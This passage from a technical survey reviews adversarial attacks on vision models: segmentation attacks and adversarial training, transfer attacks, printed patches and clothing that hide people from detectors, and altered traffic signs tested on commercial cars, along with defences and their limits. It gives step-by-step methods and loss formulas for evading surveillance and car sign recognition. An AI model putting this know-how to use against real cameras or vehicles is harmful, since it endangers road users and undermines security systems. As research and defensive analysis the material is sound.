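| 3 steps of PGD | 74.51 | 13.89 | 71.28 | 3.95 |
| 3 steps of SegPGD | 75.38 | 14.49 | 71.01 | 13.04 |
| 7 steps of PGD | 74.99 | 16.97 | 69.85 | 22.80 |
| 7 steps of SegPGD | 74.45 | 19.23 | 70.21 | 23.13 |

On Cityscapes, SegPGD helped most when the training attack had only three steps. With seven steps, ordinary PGD did nearly as well. A more efficient attack can thus partly make up for having fewer steps, which matters because each step requires another pass through the network. Gu and colleagues cite estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and segmentation needs longer attacks than classification.

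PIR-AT, the training method of Croce and colleagues, saves time by starting from a feature extractor that already resists attacks. On PASCAL VOC, UPerNet trained this way kept an mIoU of about 39% at 8/255, while the same attacks reduced the mIoU of the DDCAT networks to nearly zero at 1/255. UPerNet is also a newer design, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. On ADE20K, the same approach kept an mIoU of only about 7% at 8/255.

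Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, train on an attack that spreads from easy pixels to hard ones. They argue that a segmentation network uses the surroundings of a pixel to correct its label, so an attack should first break down the uncertain areas, such as the edges of objects. At step t, their EroSeg attack includes only correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below

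τ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t).

The threshold starts at 0.8, then rises to 0.91 after one step and 0.96 after two, so nearly all the correct pixels are soon included. Objects also get more weight than background.

TsallisPGD works in roughly the opposite order to EroSeg, starting with fairly confident pixels and ending with ordinary cross-entropy. Nobody has compared the two directly. EroSeg's order may suit the short attacks used in training, which have too few steps to flip the most confident pixels first, while TsallisPGD has 300 steps.

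A DeepLabV3 network trained on PASCAL VOC with seven-step EroSeg attacks reached an mIoU of 71.49% on clean images and 26.59% under 20 steps of PGD. Training with PGD instead gave 65.84% and 25.13%. Without adversarial training, the network scored 76.23% on clean images. EroSeg mainly helped here by reducing clean accuracy less than PGD training did.

The networks' reported scores under attack are probably too high. The EroSeg network's score fell from 39.88% after ten steps of PGD to 26.59% after twenty, so it was still falling quickly when the attack stopped. Song and colleagues do not report a longer attack on these networks, and they did not use SEA.

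How much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy is also uncertain, and evidently depends heavily on the details of the training. For PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, Song and colleagues found that training on seven-step PGD reduced the clean score from 72.84% to 56.24%. Gu and colleagues, using nominally the same method, reported a drop from 76.64% to 74.99%.

### Transfer between segmentation networks

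Xie and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred well only between similar networks. Perturbations made on their VGG-based FCN lowered the mIoU of another network with the same design, trained on a slightly larger dataset, from 67.09% to 16.36%. They lowered DeepLab's mIoU from 70.72% to 45.16% when it also used VGG to extract features, but only from 76.11% to 73.98% when it used the deeper ResNet-101.

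Perturbations transferred better between networks that shared a feature extractor than between networks that shared a task. Those made on a VGG-based detector reduced the VGG segmentation network's score from 54.87% to 43.06%, while those from an AlexNet segmentation network barely changed it. In a small test of 110 images, adding the perturbations from two detectors and two segmentation networks lowered the mAP of a detector not used to make them from 80.20% to 64.52%. The best single perturbation lowered it only to 73.86%.

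Many of the researchers behind EroSeg had earlier worked on transfer. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suggest that a perturbation fails on a new network partly because that network uses context to repair the damage. A rider, for instance, helps it to recognise the bicycle underneath. Their attack therefore hides most of the context while it computes the perturbation:

1. Divide the image into 16 equal cells.
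2. Keep one randomly placed square in each cell and black out everything else.
3. Make five such versions of the image with different squares.
4. Add up the substitute network's gradients for all five, update the perturbation and draw new squares.

The table compares attacks on a DeepLabV3+ network with ResNet-101, which scored 75.62% on clean PASCAL VOC images. The substitute was an FCN with ResNet-50, and all attacks had a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher number means fainter noise.

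| Attack | mIoU points lost | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.93 | 37.65 |
| CosPGD | 39.15 | 37.75 |
| SegPGD | 41.34 | 37.66 |
| EBAD (several substitutes) | 49.91 | 37.70 |
| MI-FGSM (averages successive gradients) | 51.10 | 32.22 |
| SegTrans | 62.60 | 30.58 |

Song and colleagues call the points lost a "success rate", but 62.60 is not the percentage of images on which the attack worked. SegTrans also used more of its budget than PGD, with noise about 7 decibels stronger, or roughly five times the average squared change to a pixel. MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because its noise was nearly as strong as SegTrans's, and SegTrans still removed 11 more points. Against a DeepLabV3+ network with adversarial training, SegTrans kept the mIoU below 40%.

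The choice of substitute seems to matter in Song and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it has little effect. Against a DeepLabV3+ network with a ResNet-101 backbone, SegTrans removed 73.56 points when the FCN substitute also used ResNet-101, 62.60 when it used ResNet-50 and 35.03 when it used the much smaller MobileNet. An attacker still gained a lot from guessing the feature extractor correctly, eight years after Xie and colleagues' tests.

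### Models that segment on request

Newer models such as Meta's Segment Anything have no fixed list of classes. A user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model outlines the object there. The attacker usually cannot know where the user will click, so one perturbation has to work for many possible prompts. Because the model doesn't assign class labels, the attacker has to make the outline disappear or cover the wrong area.

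In their paper on EroSeg, Song and colleagues cite two such attacks from their own group. *DarkSAM* (2024) aims to make Segment Anything "segment nothing", and *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) attacks its successor, SAM 2, with universal perturbations designed to work across prompts.

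## Object detectors attacked with printed patches and clothing

Xie and colleagues' Dense Adversary Generation made object detectors fail by slightly changing the pixels of an image, but a person being filmed by a security camera cannot edit its images. Researchers therefore began to print their attacks on stop signs, cardboard and clothing. Most of these are adversarial patches, visible patterns that cover a limited area but can have any contrast. They often work well in their inventors' tests, but existing attacks mostly failed when researchers tried them on commercial cars.

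### From many candidate boxes to one detection

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked the YOLOv2 detector in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). YOLOv2 computes all its boxes in one pass. It divides the image into 32 × 32 pixel cells and makes five predictions for each cell. A 416 × 416 pixel image has 13 × 13 cells, which gives 845 candidate boxes. Each prediction contains the box's position and size, an object score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class.

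Several candidates usually cover the same object. The detector drops low-scoring candidates and removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), as in segmentation.

Duplicate boxes make an object hard to hide. Suppose three boxes cover a pedestrian with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the detector reports boxes that score above 0.5. Normally the detector keeps the first box and discards the other two as duplicates. If an attack lowers only the first box's score to 0.1, the detector keeps the second box instead and still finds the pedestrian. The attacker has to push all three scores below 0.5. Faster R-CNN is hard to fool for the same reason, because the boxes it proposes also overlap.

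Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A box typically counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision (AP) summarises precision as recall rises, with boxes added from most to least confident, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes.

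A drop in mAP does not show whether an attack made the detector miss objects or report false ones. In an image of two people, a detector might report three boxes, of which only the most and least confident are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one person and 2/3 when it has found both, so the AP is about 0.83. If an attack removes the least confident box, the AP falls to 0.5. If it instead adds a false box with the highest confidence, precision falls to 1/2 at both points, and the AP is again 0.5.

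An attack that hides a stop sign from a car's detector may cause the car to drive through a junction, and one that makes the detector report a sign that isn't there may cause the car to brake suddenly. An attack can also change an object's label, for example from one speed limit to another, or misplace its box so that the car misjudges where a pedestrian is.

A patch can hide objects without overlapping them. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes an early patch by Liu and colleagues that worked anywhere in a digital image and lowered a YOLO detector's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%.

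### Surviving the printer and the camera

Several things distort a printed pattern before it reaches the detector. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras add noise and blur, and the light changes. The pattern also shrinks with distance and looks narrower from the side. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out that rescaling mixes neighbouring colours, so fine detail disappears. A fine black and white chequerboard, for instance, turns grey. They train patches made of larger areas of uniform colour, and report better results in both digital and physical tests.

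The usual remedy for these distortions is expectation over transformation, which averages the attacker's loss over many random views of the pattern. Yakura and Sakuma did much the same for sound when they averaged over room echoes. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted the technique from image classifiers to Faster R-CNN. For a stop sign s and a chosen wrong class y′, they set out to

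minimise the average over x and t of [ (1/m) Σᵢ L(proposal i in M(x, s, t), y′) ] + c‖s − s₀‖₂².

Here M pastes the sign onto a background x after a random transformation t, such as rotation or resizing. The sum covers the m proposals that Faster R-CNN keeps, s₀ is an ordinary stop sign, and c sets how strongly the attack avoids visible changes. Removing duplicate proposals has no usable gradient, so in each round the attack runs that step first, then adjusts the sign while treating the surviving boxes as fixed.

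Chen and colleagues changed only the red area and left the white lettering intact, so people could still read the sign. They photographed printed signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column also includes photographs in which the detector found nothing.

| Attacker's goal | Strength of change | Chosen class | Any result except "stop sign" |
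|---|---|---|---|
| Person | strong | 87% | 93% |
| Person | weak | 13% | 13% |
| Sports ball | strong | 40% | 93% |
| Sports ball | weak | 27% | 53% |
| Any mistake | strong | – | 73% |
| Any mistake | weak | – | 53% |

The strong changes were plainly visible. Even these signs failed to fool the detector at an angle of 60°, probably because the random transformations had not simulated such oblique views.

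The researchers also filmed the strong signs from a car driving at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with an ordinary stop sign alongside. Faster R-CNN recognised the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, reported a person in 190 and found nothing in 214. The researchers ran the detector on the recorded video, so the results do not show how a car would have reacted.

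The attacks transferred weakly and unevenly to seven other detectors. Each detector found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 photographs of the untargeted sign. One detector missed the sports-ball sign in every photograph, while two others found it in all of them.

### A patch that hides a person

Stop signs all look alike, whereas people differ in clothing, build and posture. Thys and colleagues therefore trained a patch on photographs of many people. Their method works as follows:

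1. Run YOLOv2 on the photographs and record the boxes around people.
2. Paste the current patch at a fixed position in each box, after rotating it by up to 20° and randomly changing its size, brightness, contrast and noise.
3. Run YOLOv2 again and compute the loss.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the patch's pixels, then repeat from line 2.

The loss has three terms:

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj.

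- L_nps is the non-printability score. For each pixel, it adds the distance from the pixel's colour to the nearest colour that the printer can produce.
- L_tv is the total variation, which measures roughness. Each pixel adds √(a² + b²), where a and b are its differences from the next pixels across and down. Differences of 0.3 and 0.4 add 0.5.
- L_obj is the highest object score anywhere in the image.

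The weights α and β set the trade-off between keeping the patch printable and smooth and making the attack strong. Using the highest object score also deals with duplicate boxes, because once the attack has lowered the top box's score below another's, it targets the box that now scores highest.

Thys and colleagues also tried lowering either the score for the class "person" or the product of the two scores. The table gives recall on test photographs with digitally pasted patches.

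| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers class score | 77.58% |
| Lowers product of object and class scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers object score | 26.46% |

Recall without a patch is 100% because the researchers used YOLOv2's own detections as the correct answers. The best patch hid about 74% of the people the detector would otherwise have found. Lowering the class score tends to make the detector label a person as another object instead of removing the box. One patch trained on the product of the scores looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

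Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch about 40 centimetres wide. They judged that it worked well if held in the right position, but gave no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

### Patches for detectors the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker rarely knows which detector a camera system uses. One response is to disrupt more of the steps that detectors share. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, introduce TriPatch, which combines three losses. The first lowers the confidence of boxes labelled "person", and the second reduces their overlap with the true boxes. The third concerns duplicate removal. For pairs of high-scoring boxes i and j, with confidences cᵢ and cⱼ, it averages

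log(1 + exp(IoU(i, j) − τ)) · cᵢ · cⱼ,

where τ is the overlap at which the detector deletes a duplicate.

The formula for this term penalises overlap, so minimising it pushes boxes apart and should help more of them survive, although Yan and colleagues say it makes boxes more likely to delete one another. The term also falls as the confidences fall, which may be why it helps the attack. In their tests, removing any one of the three losses weakened the attack.

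Each detector's output on clean images counted as 100%. On photographs of pedestrians, TriPatch patches made for the detector under attack lowered mAP to 0.89% for YOLOv2, 6.95% for YOLOv9 and 28.40% for Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.66%, 15.78% and 39.41% for patches made with Thys and colleagues' method. When TriPatch patches made for one detector were used against another, mAP still stayed below 45%. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which detector was attacked in these transfer tests, so the results do not show which detectors make the best substitutes. The measured physical tests covered distances of only 0.5 to 1.5 metres, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film.

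Training one patch against several detectors is another way to improve transfer. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a patch called AdvAD against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested it on both and on SSD, which was not used in training. The table gives mAP on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs.

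| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.89% | 46.95% | 56.89% |
| Thys and colleagues' method, trained on YOLOv5 | 25.24% | 33.57% | 37.47% |
| AdvAD | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |

The grey patch shows how well the detectors do when something merely covers part of each object. The older method already causes most of the loss beyond that, so training on two detectors gives a modest improvement. AdvAD also adjusts the weight of each detector during training, but leaving this out changed the results by less than half a percentage point. Zhu and colleagues support their claims about physical attacks with pictures but give no measured success rate.

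An attacker who can query the detector does not need a substitute. PatchBandit, which MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) present in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, uses only the boxes and confidence scores that the detector returns. It works as follows:

1. Choose a promising place for a small patch, based on earlier results and features such as closeness to an object.
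2. Try random variations of the patch and measure how much each lowers the confidence of the image's top class.
3. Change the patch in the direction of the variations that worked best.
4. Enlarge the patch if progress stalls.
5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or reaches its query limit.

The attack succeeds if the top class loses at least 0.25 of its confidence and falls to 0.10 or below. It succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5 (median 1,079 queries), 89.7% for Faster R-CNN (median 177) and 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer-based detector (median 290). These medians are from the paper's results table, but its text gives a median of 49 for YOLOv5.

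The figure for Faster R-CNN is doubtful because the same table lists a confidence drop of only 0.075, which is hard to reconcile with the required 0.25. An attack also counts as successful if the detector mislabels the object, as when a printed patch changed "bicycle" to "motorbike". Each patch is tailored to one image, and the physical evidence comes from a small pilot. The method is therefore better established as a digital attack than as a way to prepare a patch for an unknown street scene.

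### Clothing that bends with the body

A patch on a board has to face the camera. Clothing can carry a pattern on all sides of the body, but cloth stretches and folds. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers dealt with this. A 2022 method repeated one pattern across the fabric so that any part of it would contain the attack. A 2023 method put the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a person, rendered the model from many angles and simulated the bending of the cloth.

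Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of model and also shifted the pattern randomly during training, because clothes sit differently on different bodies. They printed the result on fabric and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two people then turned in circles four metres from a camera. They counted the attack as successful on a video frame if Faster R-CNN found no person with both confidence and IoU above 0.5.

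The researchers tested nine defences. Some try to find and remove the patch from the image, and others limit unusual activity inside the network. The table gives success rates for two sets of clothes, one made against the undefended detector and the other against three versions at once: undefended, adversarially trained and protected by FNC.

| Defence | Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
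| None | – | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| LGS | weakens areas with sharp changes between pixels | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | filters areas with unusually varied pixels | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| Jedi | finds such areas and paints over them | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| SAC | finds and removes patches with a trained network | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | finds patches with a trained network | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | limits strong internal activity everywhere | 95.31% | 98.44% |
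| APE | limits unusual internal activity near a suspected patch | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| UDF | adds a trained defensive frame | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| Adversarial training | trains on faint perturbations | 5.47% | 64.84% |

The clothes succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as against no defence at all, which suggests that these two defences did not recognise the clothes as patches. Adversarial training did best, with an attack success rate of 5.47%, although its training attacks were faint changes to the whole image. That low rate overstated its robustness, because clothes made specifically against it succeeded 76.56% of the time.

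Patch size also matters. In a digital test, the FNC defence kept the detector's AP above 53% against patches of the usual size, even when the attacker took it into account. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide, FNC no longer helped against such an attacker.

The clothes were least effective from the side, where the camera captured less of the pattern. They succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front against every defence. The experiment had only two wearers, so it provides little evidence of how well the clothes would work on people of different builds.

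Removing suspected patches can also harm the detector when nobody is attacking it. In the digital tests, when people wore harmless random patterns, the detector's AP fell only to 88.52% without a defense, but to 48.46% with SAC.

### What certified defences can guarantee

Certified defences against patches, like those against synonym swaps, prove that no attack within stated limits can change the answer. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) mention two such methods, PatchCleanser and PatchVeto, in *The Unseen Adversaries*. PatchCleanser covers parts of an image with masks in two rounds. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the whole patch, so the classifier works on an image without the attack. The defence can certify an image if the classifier gives the right answer under every relevant pair of masks.

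This guarantee depends on the maximum size of the patch. A shirt and trousers cover most of the body, so a mask large enough to hide them would also hide most of the person. A detector must also find every object in the scene, whereas an image classifier returns only one label.

Kumar and Agarwal tested the simpler task of recognising whether an image contains a patch. Some of their methods were about 99% accurate when the same patch had appeared in training. A different network performed best when the test patches were new, so high accuracy on familiar patches is a poor guide to how well a defence will work against new ones.

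### The same patch from other viewpoints

Many digital tests paste a flat patch onto an image, even when a real patch would look narrow or be partly hidden. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead reconstruct a real scene in 3D from photographs, attach the patch to an object's surface and compute how it would look from other positions. They checked this method against printed patches in seven real scenes, with about 305 photographs per scene. In this check, the attack tried to make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label. The table gives success rates for some viewing conditions.

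| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All | all | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The flat overlay was badly wrong for close, oblique views. But the printed patch worked well at similar angles from one to three metres, so the angle alone does not explain its failure up close. AdvScene greatly overestimated how well the attack worked beyond three metres, and its overall figure is almost exactly right partly because errors in different conditions cancel out.

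Yuan and Zhang then used the method on 59 scenes centred on single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, including attacks meant to hide objects from the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The patches usually worked best near the viewpoint they were made for. In the driving scenes, moving the camera one way often weakened the attack more than moving it the other, since a car passes a roadside sign on one side. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

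### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) to find out whether such attacks work more widely. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with three published attacks, each made on two substitute detectors.

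Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both hid a stop sign from the same car model in all three runs. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, never worked. The original code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks, and their versions performed about as well as the originals or better on the detectors they were made for. All the runs took place at 5 miles per hour in good light, so the results do not cover ordinary traffic or bad weather.

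The cars' memory of detected signs may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. Because one brief detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed throughout the approach, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once.

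Divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in period j. Then

success in hiding = f₁ · f₂ ⋯ fₘ,

success in inventing = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) ⋯ (1 − fₘ).

If the approach is divided into five periods, an attack that hides a sign 80% of the time in each period hides it in all five 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. An attack that makes the detector report a nonexistent sign 20% of the time in each period succeeds at least once 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time.

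Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to measurements of printed stop-sign attacks on academic detectors, with full access to the detectors' weights:

| Hiding attack | Average success over distances | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The formulas assume the periods are independent. If a constant condition such as lighting makes an attack succeed or fail throughout an approach, the true hiding rate will be higher than the product.

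Memory also cannot explain every failed attack on real cars. All six attacks failed on the one car that did not store detected signs, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did store them. Differences between the commercial detectors and the academic substitutes probably matter too, but the manufacturers keep their systems secret.

The results are less reassuring for attacks that make a detector report a stop sign that isn't there, which Wang and colleagues did not test on the cars. They estimate that, on unfamiliar academic detectors, SIB succeeds 64.2% of the time at creating a false stop sign and 12.4% of the time at hiding a real one. A defence can defeat a hiding attack by revealing the sign once, but it has to block a false sign every time.

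Attackers have since reported better results on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image model to design adversarial signs in a chosen visual style. The paper reports an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests across different distances, angles and lighting, and up to 97% on the systems in two top-selling cars. This best result shows that the failure of older attacks is weak evidence that a commercial system will resist a new one, though tests on two models can't establish how many other cars are vulnerable.
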